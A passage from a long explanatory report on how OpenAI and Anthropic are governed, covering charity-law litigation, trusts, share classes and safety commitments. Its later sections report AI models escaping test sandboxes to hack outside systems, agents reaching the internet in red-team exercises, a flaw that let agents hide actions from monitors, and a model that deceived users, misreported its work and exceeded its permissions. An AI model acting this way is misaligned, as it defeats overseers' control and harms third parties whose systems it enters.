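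None of this is available yet at OpenAI, which is still private. At the $852 billion valuation reported in The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. The Paypers reports that OpenAI may list as early as 2027, which would lower its threshold to $2 million too.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The only major trial over OpenAI's mission was about charity law. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, contributed $38 million and left its board in 2018. He started a rival company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024. He argued that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had "stolen a charity" by building a for-profit business out of an organisation meant to benefit the public.

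Three of Musk's claims reached the jury: that OpenAI and its leaders breached a charitable trust, that they unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest corporate backer, helped with the breach. According to The Free Press Journal, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports that OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, and that advanced AI was too expensive to develop without a commercial arm.

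Twelve former OpenAI employees submitted a brief early in the case, in April 2025. They said that the company had used the Charter and the nonprofit's control to recruit and retain people, and that staff treated the Charter's commitments as binding. The brief is some of the best evidence that the Charter was persuasive, because the former employees had made career decisions partly because of it. It is weaker evidence that the Charter affected what OpenAI built, since managers could ignore the Charter when setting launch dates even if the company used it to recruit. The former employees also had an interest in the dispute, as they had publicly opposed the restructuring.

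Those who filed the brief did so as *amici curiae*, people outside the case who offer a court information or arguments. That role gave them no claim of their own, so the judge never had to decide whether OpenAI owed them anything.

After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict on May 18, 2026 was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have rejected it, but she adopted it immediately and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jurors found that any harm to him had occurred before the cut-off dates, which IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives as August 2021 for the charitable trust claim, August 2022 for the unjust enrichment claim and November 2021 for a third claim.

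The court therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but no ruling appears to have followed.

Time limits on lawsuits would be a problem for employees, if they had a claim at all. The limitation period can start when a plaintiff should have noticed the problem, and people inside a company tend to notice early. OpenAI used this argument against Musk, who had been close to its inner workings in the early years. A researcher who spent three years trying to fix a problem internally could find that she had waited too long to sue. An attorney general has more time. In California, the limit is ten years for cases about charitable assets.

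### Dropping or rewording a purpose

Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. The company had given up that status by May 2024, about a year later, but few people outside it knew until CNBC reported the change in August 2025. Musk was suing OpenAI during that period for abandoning its mission.

Delaware's 2013 law let a company stop being a PBC only if holders of two-thirds of its stock approved. The original bill also gave stockholders appraisal rights when a company made certain changes to its certificate. A stockholder who opposed such a change could have a court set a fair price for her shares and make the company pay it. In 2017, section 363 still had the heading "votes required; appraisal rights". Amendments in 2020 removed both the voting requirement and the appraisal rights, and the section now deals only with mergers between PBCs and nonprofits.

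A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can now give up that status under the ordinary rules for amending a certificate. The board proposes the change and a majority of the voting stock approves it, unless the company's certificate requires a larger vote. At Anthropic, a single share held by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). The amendments that made it easier to leave PBC status also made it easier to adopt, and both changes helped attract more companies. The software company Veeva Systems became a PBC in 2021, eight years after it went public.

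A company can also keep its status and change the wording of its mission. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) compared the versions on the company's tax forms. The latest says OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and no longer contains the word "safely". Gioino connects the change to the restructuring and reports concern that OpenAI would pay less attention to safety as it tried to earn more.

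The new wording matches the mission in the 2018 Charter, which didn't include "safely" either, and the purpose that the open letter quoted from the nonprofit's articles before the restructuring. The attorneys general probably lost no power when "safely" disappeared from the tax form, because a summary there doesn't define what a charity may do with its assets. But the researcher lost a sentence in an official filing that described OpenAI's mission as safe AI and was easy to quote to a manager. She can still quote the Charter's promise to build "safe and beneficial AGI", but she can't ask a court to enforce it.

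## How mission trusts and guardian boards hold power over a company

A board of directors hires and dismisses the chief executive, who hires the managers. Anyone who chooses most of the directors can therefore change how a company weighs safety against revenue without proving in court that somebody broke the law. Stockholders have this power in an ordinary company, but Anthropic and OpenAI have each given much of it to a mission guardian.

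When Anthropic introduced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that AI might create unusually large externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a company's transactions. Customers and suppliers can refuse to deal with a company or demand a better price, but someone who falls ill because a model helped somebody make a pathogen may never have dealt with the company, and so had no way to charge it for the risk. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets directors take such people into account, but stockholders still elect the directors, so Anthropic used the trust to change who elects them.

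### The trust's design in 2023

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the trust they designed while working as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trustees hold a special class of stock, Class T, which is worth very little but lets them elect some of the company's directors. At first they could elect one of five. That number would rise to two and then to three, a majority, as time passed or the company raised more money.

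Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. One of them, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety. Another ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and the other three ran charities. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive. Anthropic designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company.

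An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to serve a purpose instead of particular people. Its trustees must use their powers to make the company balance profit, its mission and the interests of those it affects. The company can enforce this duty, as can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. A researcher who thought the trustees were neglecting safety would have to persuade the company or those stockholders to sue.

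Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change Anthropic's trust. The trustees can agree on changes with the stockholders. Until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the directors, they could also agree on changes with the board. And a large enough supermajority of stockholders can override the trustees, a power Anthropic calls a failsafe. The required supermajority grows over time because, Anthropic explained, it would need to correct an experimental structure most often in the early years, and the stakes would be higher later.

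### How firm the trust's majority is

Anthropic promised in 2023 that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. On April 14, 2026, it announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given directors chosen by the trust a majority. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes the announcement but answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust really elects a majority.

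Trustees with the power to appoint most of a board can lose control of it by leaving a seat empty, without anyone changing a rule. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a guide by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the company's board as it stood in early October. It had seven seats. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected an investor, Yasmin Razavi. The trust could fill the other four seats, but one was vacant. It had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

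### The five classes of stock

Anthropic gave its founders a separate source of power when it prepared to list on the stock market. It set out five classes of common stock in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on October 26. Only one class was for sale, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported. NDTV Profit, Financial Express and Zvi Mowshowitz describe the classes as follows:

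| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, which belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, on a single share | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; generally no other votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
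| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority decides, so four people can direct 50.1% of the general vote. The founders also own ordinary shares. After the listing, according to Financial Express, these gave each of them another 1.6% of the total voting power. If all seven vote together, they have

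50.1% + 7 × 1.6% = 61.3%.

All the other owners of Class A stock have 38.7% between them.

The founders' votes elect the directors the trust does not choose and decide most other stockholder matters, but they cannot fill the trust's seats. Both arrangements were in place when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November.

The trust's power over the board has also weakened one of the usual checks on management. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so Anthropic doesn't need an independent committee to oversee nominations and corporate governance. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee.

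The Class F share will disappear once most of the founders have left. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a structure companies once commonly used to slow hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, although he thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trust's current chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Trustees with that background would need someone to explain why an unfinished test matters.

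### What the trustees can do about one launch

Suppose the researcher with the unfinished tests wants the trustees to delay her company's launch. The trustees can choose directors but can't order a delay, and NDTV Profit points out that they have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. They would have to persuade the directors to act or replace enough of them with people who would, and two weeks is a short time to do either.

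Anthropic did not design the trust for disputes like hers. It gave the example of the trust making sure that the company's leaders have an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of putting speed to market above everything else. Directors who know that the trustees can remove them may take more care over every launch, but nothing obliges them to produce a document about any particular launch.

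The trustees might not hear about the problem. They receive advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company, but a launch may never come before the board. They also have a broad right to request any information reasonably related to the trust's purpose, although the company can refuse requests that would expose confidential customer information or involve clearly unreasonable expense. But the trustees have to know what to ask for, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor its lawyers' account mentions any way for an employee to contact them. The biologist's fish survey, by contrast, goes to the responsible official with the proposal, whether or not he asked to see it.

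The researcher's best route for raising a warning is probably the board's safety and risk committee. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the committee's members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had appointed both, and the trustees can replace them.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's guardian is its nonprofit parent, called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a researcher there, analyse its powers in detail in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026).

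The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the PBC that runs the business, and it can remove any of them. The other stockholders can remove up to a third of the directors in a year with two-thirds of their votes, but the Foundation can immediately choose the replacements. It has this control even though it owned only 26% of the company when the structure began. Microsoft owned 27%, and other investors and current and former employees owned 47%. The Foundation can also veto changes to the company's mission and certain major transactions.

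Like Anthropic's trustees, the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors. But they mostly oversee themselves. At the start, seven of the eight directors also sat on the company's board, and one of the eight was Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

The Safety and Security Committee is slightly more separate, because its chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The committee reviews the safety and security of models during development and at release. It can halt a launch or order the company to reduce a risk. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over individual models.

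The committee's involvement may also affect what the company's directors can consider. On safety and security issues, the directors must consider only the mission, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware define those issues to include all the actions and decisions of the committee's members. If the committee took up the researcher's complaint, a director would therefore find it hard to argue that the launch was an ordinary business question on which he could weigh the cost to investors.

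### Who can enforce OpenAI's commitments

The Foundation has these powers largely because the two attorneys general insisted on them. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its nonprofit into a large stockholder without control. It was under financial pressure because SoftBank, an investment company, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap on investors' profits. In May 2025, after talks with the offices of both attorneys general, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control but kept its plan to remove the cap. The attorneys general had enough leverage without a court order because OpenAI needed their approval.

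The attorneys general set out their conditions in October 2025, in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. The Foundation had to keep its power to appoint directors, the safety committee had to keep its existing powers, and most of the company's directors had to be independent of management.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the attorneys general can intervene if OpenAI breaks these conditions. In their view, the officials could apparently also intervene if the Foundation appointed, or failed to remove, directors who acted against the mission, and in principle if a safety committee did not do its job. A safety researcher is not a party to either document, so she could only report a breach to the attorneys general.

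The officials who can enforce the conditions can also relax them. An interviewee told Fortune (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask for changes to the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

### The case against guardians

Fried and Reiter think that guardians of this kind are risky for investors and may be bad for the mission too. Their argument has five steps:

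1. Benefit to society is open-ended, unlike profit, so a company can't reward guardians according to how much of it they produce.
2. The guardians appoint one another and investors can't replace them. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals".
3. Critics usually expect such people to do too little, because investors, business partners, founders and employees with shares will all press them to give way. But people who answer to nobody may also do too much.
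4. Guardians who do too much can harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble".
5. A company that wants guardians can reduce the danger by giving a supermajority of investors the power to remove them.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The claim about double trouble is empirical, and the evidence for it comes from two companies, an ice cream maker and OpenAI, whose directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

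### Ben & Jerry's

Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To secure the deal, it agreed that independent directors would protect the ice cream company's social mission and brand. They held nine of the 11 seats on the board and chose their own successors. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

The two sides kept their disputes private for about 20 years. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory was inconsistent with its values. It would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever had objected to the decision. At least half a dozen US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued.

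Unilever settled with Zinger in June 2022 by transferring to him the rights to keep selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories indefinitely. He no longer needed a licence from the directors, who had tried to end the sales. The directors sued Unilever, which later moved its ice cream brands into a separate business, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. At the end of 2025, Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that removed the board's chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

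These events certainly cost Unilever a lot, but the amount is uncertain. Fried and Reiter report that the company lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period, but Unilever published disappointing financial results around the same time. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

The case is less convincing as evidence that guardians with too much power defeat their own mission, since the directors' plan seems to have failed at least partly because they had too little. They could announce a boycott, but Unilever controlled the staff and the assets. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, changed the announcement to include a promise to stay in Israel, against the directors' wishes, and Unilever kept that promise. If the directors had controlled operations, they might have ended the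 sales.

The directors also had some successes. By their account, they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. When it settled their first lawsuit, Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to give $5 million to humanitarian and human rights groups, although the two sides later fought over which groups should get the money. Fried and Reiter count such payments as a cost to Unilever, but someone judging the directors by their mission might count the payments as a small gain.

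Fried and Reiter found only three companies whose guardians can override investors for the sake of a mission that conflicts sharply with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. They excluded the clothing company Patagonia because it has no investors, and the drug company Novo Nordisk because its controlling foundation's aims fit well with making money. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave very few cases for predicting how guardians will behave.

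Under its earlier structure, OpenAI also gave every investor fair warning, in a notice that advised viewing the investment "in the spirit of a donation". Fried and Reiter think the risk remains at OpenAI, partly because directors must still disregard profit on questions of safety.

### Who holds Anthropic's kill switch

Anthropic already has Fried and Reiter's remedy, a failsafe that they call a "kill switch". They argue that it limits the harm guardians can do to investors, but accept that it also makes the guardians more likely to do too little. Anthropic's lawyers had already defended the failsafe as a safeguard for stockholders. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that during OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it couldn't.

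The prospectus, which came out five months after Fried and Reiter's paper, suggests that outside investors may be unable to use this remedy on their own. Fried and Reiter define investors as people who buy shares mainly for the financial return. Two of Anthropic's largest, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, hold non-voting stock, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Holders of Class A stock other than the founders have only 38.7% of the general vote. If the failsafe counts votes in the same way, outside investors would need the founders' votes to use it.

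If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, these insiders can use Anthropic's kill switch without the investors whom Fried and Reiter wanted to protect. The insiders' extra votes come from Class F and Class E shares, which carry no right to profits.

The trust agreement should set out who holds which powers over Anthropic. According to loops, nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation, as it stood in early October, let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent. Any override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

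If insiders held the override, the trust would be much better at resisting outside investors than at resisting the founders. If the trustees lost confidence in Dario Amodei and began replacing directors to remove him, Amodei and his six co-founders would be among the people who could stop them. The founders have money at stake, since they own about 10% of Anthropic between them, so the trustees would have some accountability in Fried and Reiter's sense, but it would be to some of the managers they are supposed to oversee.

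Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The company also said the structure could make it harder for stockholders to vote out directors.

The Standard reports that even if the trust lost its Class T share to somebody with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the certificate's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The researcher could then rely only on the balancing duty.

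### Guardians who do too little

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, makes the more common criticism. In Fried and Reiter's summary, it concludes that AI companies' drift towards profit may be "inevitable". It calls employees who receive shares "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will care more about profit than about the social mission.

The trust's design offers reasonable protection against trustees acting in their own interests, because trustees without a financial stake gain nothing from a higher share price and ordinary investors can't easily replace them. The trustees' likely beliefs are a harder problem. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders think the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A trustee who agrees has a mission-based reason to approve almost any launch, because they would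 see falling behind as a loss for safety too.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that the public will gain much if only one or two companies have guardians, because competitors without them will take up whatever profitable opportunities the guardians refuse. Anthropic replies that a commercially successful company can encourage its competitors to adopt better safety practices, which it calls a "race to the top". Both arguments make a refusal to launch harder to justify. A guardian might do more good by insisting on practices that other companies could copy, such as completing certain tests before release.

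Anthropic's Class E stock partly addresses the worry about employees. Mowshowitz says employees receive these votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The votes therefore go mostly to people who have given up some of their personal gain from a higher share price. They still have an interest in the price, because a rise would give the charities they support more money. An employee who plans to pay for malaria treatment with her shares could have a strong moral reason to protect their value.

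Class E may still matter to internal safety staff. If the founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust, researchers who have pledged shares can vote against the founders. Each researcher would have only a small part of the vote, and none could use it to delay a launch, but together they might be able to keep in office trustees who had listened to them.

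## What happened when AI safety staff appealed to the mission

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their strongest power as guardians of its mission and dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive of the company they controlled. He returned within five days. In later disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff and managers often talked about the mission but rarely mentioned the documents that define it.

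### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Four of the board's six directors voted to dismiss Altman on November 17. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but didn't name a dangerous product or a broken rule. They also said they remained committed to OpenAI's mission.

More of their reasons came out in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Board members and executives testified that Altman had resisted the board's oversight and had allegedly been dishonest with senior colleagues (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, said he had spent months gathering evidence beforehand. When Musk's lawyer put the accusations to him, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them.

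In testimony more directly about safety, Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

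Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, said in recorded testimony that Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no". Murati now runs a competing AI company, which is a reason for some caution. If she is right, the episode is very close to the dispute between the safety researcher and her head of product. In both cases, a model was due for review before launch, and a senior manager found a way to argue that the review didn't apply.

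The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so no court decided whose account was true (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). During the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said the case came down to "who the jurors are going to believe". According to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*, trustworthiness mattered much more to the case than any corporate document.

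The testimony suggests that the dismissal was mainly a dispute over whether the board could rely on what Altman told it. That dispute still concerned the mission indirectly, because directors who learn about a launch from the news can't weigh its dangers beforehand. But the dismissal did not come from safety staff finding a hazard and asking the board to stop a product.

TIME wrote that Altman's dismissal seemed likely to sink OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion. The directors had no legal duty to protect that value, but the employees had a financial stake in it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

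The employees cited the mission against the directors. In their letter, they accused the board of lacking care for "our mission and employees", and complained that the directors had told the company's leaders that destroying OpenAI "would be consistent with the mission". The directors had a point if the mission is taken literally, because a duty to humanity could require a company to close, but few employees would have joined OpenAI on that understanding.

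Altman returned, and Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had all voted to dismiss him, lost their board seats. Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist the following year that without external oversight, self-regulation of this kind would "end up unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

Profit is probably only part of the explanation. Murati had serious complaints about Altman, yet she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared that the company would fall apart. The directors never gave the staff one. Under section 102, an agency official has to set out the evidence before acting, and others can comment on it. OpenAI's directors could act first and explain almost nothing, which made the dismissal quick but left them with few allies when Microsoft and the staff pushed back. A detailed account might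 not have persuaded employees with valuable shares, but it would have given those worried about safety something to defend.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, four months before the dismissal, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to the problem over the next four years.

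Product teams needed the same chips to train models and serve customers, so keeping the promise would have a visible cost. The cost was smaller than it sounded, though, because 20% referred to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Call that amount *C*. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the share would be

0.2*C* ÷ 10*C* = 2%.

The promise also had no schedule, so the company could refuse a request in the first year and say it still had three years left to catch up.

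Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never given the team the promised computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Fortune cited people familiar with the team's work, and OpenAI published no figures that would let outsiders check their account. A promised share of computing power is much easier to measure than a duty to humanity, but a weakness of this kind of mandate is that only the company could see how it was dividing up its chips.

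Sutskever and Leike resigned that month. Leike said publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute", that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that OpenAI needed a "cultural change". Altman replied, "we have a lot more to do; we are committed to doing it". OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning. A safety researcher who resigns from an AI company can hurt it more than a biologist who resigns from a dam agency, because a competitor may hire her. This gives well-known researchers some bargaining power independent of any mandate. They can use it only once at each company, and after they leave, someone else has to argue for the safety team's chips.

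### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

When Leike joined Anthropic, the company had a stricter written promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Each level of ability required a matching level of safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic promised to pause until they were.

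A company policy with a set threshold was much more useful to a researcher than a mission, because she could tell her head of product that the model had reached the threshold and that the policy required them to wait. The policy resembled an action-forcing provision, and in one respect it was stricter than section 102 of the National Environmental Policy Act, which lets an official go ahead once he has studied the harm.

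Anthropic removed the promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports. A researcher who wants a pause now has to persuade the company that it has a significant lead, as well as that the model is dangerous.

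Under the previous version, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could therefore advise against the rewrite but not veto it. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority of the board only in April. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the trustees' advice.

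Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change, saying that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors continued. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also defended it in a post on the forum LessWrong, though he expected some people to be upset about the move away from hard commitments. Anthropic's other safety staff may have reacted differently from Karnofsky.

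Kaplan's argument is reasonable if a pause by one company only changes which company releases a dangerous model first. But competition was also the reason for having a promise, since a company with no rivals would find it easy to wait. In its Charter, OpenAI responds to the fear of a race in the opposite way, by promising to stop competing in certain circumstances. According to TIME, Dario Amodei wrote most of the Charter before he left to found Anthropic. Neither company has yet shown that it can keep such a promise during a race.

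Anthropic's rewrite is the clearest case of a company changing the text when following it might become expensive. It does not show that anyone there had cited the old text to oppose a particular launch and been overruled.

### The pauses of 2026

A few months later both companies stopped some of their work anyway. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity tests run with outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

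The best-documented pause began on September 20. An OpenAI model that was supposed to train offline got around the restriction and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and most other uses of its most capable models. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

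This is roughly the condition that Anthropic had removed from its policy in February. OpenAI set the condition for itself after the incident and also decided when it had met it.

The pause lasted 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents succeeded by finding previously unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws, blocked internet access and resumed training on October 1.

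METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They also found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

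These pauses delayed both companies in a race they care about, so they were more than gestures. But no one needed to appeal to the mission to bring them about. Any company whose software breaks into other people's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, so it has a reason to stop and find the fault. The timing fits that explanation well, since each pause came within weeks of an incident, or sooner.

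### The model OpenAI didn't release

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better test because the problem was in a product OpenAI was about to sell. The company planned to release it in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool. It was better than earlier models at finishing long tasks without help. On September 28, OpenAI said it would not release the model.

The safety team's tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and didn't always report truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse than Astra at staying within its permissions. It carried on with tasks without asking the user and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* reports these details from a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety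 systems.

Jain described the decision as a trade-off. OpenAI wanted a model that didn't give up when a task became difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on that. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation, Jain said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. None of the reports names the person or committee that made the final decision.

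OpenAI gave up something of value. It made the announcement the day before its annual conference for software developers, where it has often presented new models, and it competes hard with Anthropic for those customers. But it still had plenty to show. It had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. A company loses much less by holding back one model in a quick series than by holding back its only flagship.

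The mission may have helped the safety team win this time by making managers more willing to listen, but Jain's published statements refer to a "bar" and not to the Charter, the certificate of incorporation or the directors' duty to put safety first. Nobody appears to have reported that the Safety and Security Committee used its power to halt a release.

OpenAI's safety framework doesn't obviously explain the decision either. GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's "critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with restrictions. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra over deception and exceeding permissions. If a risk threshold in the framework had decided the matter, one might have expected OpenAI to hold back the earlier model instead. The framework may still have required the tests or set the bar that Jain mentioned.

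Customer demand is a more convincing explanation. A programmer who lets a model work on her code for hours wants it to ask before doing anything drastic and to tell her truthfully what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra's failings were both safety problems and product defects, so the head of product could have agreed with the safety team without caring about humanity's long-term future.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of two US government agencies. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that an experimental model had also accessed an Australian health system's database. After that summer's incidents, releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its permissions would have been hard to defend if something went wrong.

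OpenAI faced mixed pressure from government. It was about to meet President Trump, who had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more specific powers over OpenAI, but there is no report that they intervened. A company preparing to sell shares has another reason to avoid a scandal, though nothing published connects OpenAI's possible listing to this decision.

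The incidents and the risk to customers probably mattered more than the mission. But neither could have stopped this model without the safety team. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its own actions, and a manager could have mistaken the same behaviour for helpful persistence. The safety team had measured the problem before the launch and could compare the results with the previous model's. Managers found these measurements harder to dismiss than a preference, as agencies had in Friesema and Culhane's research.

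### Three researchers who talked to outsiders

Three days after announcing that decision, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact for it. Wang was a programme manager who had helped popularise the idea of "pacing" AI development, the subject of a petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed.

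The dispute was about a method of keeping models under control. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and safety staff can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Some new designs may improve a model's performance but make its reasoning harder to read. Korbak and Balesni had helped lead the argument for keeping that reasoning readable, both at OpenAI and across the industry. OpenAI wanted to keep the designs secret from its competitors.

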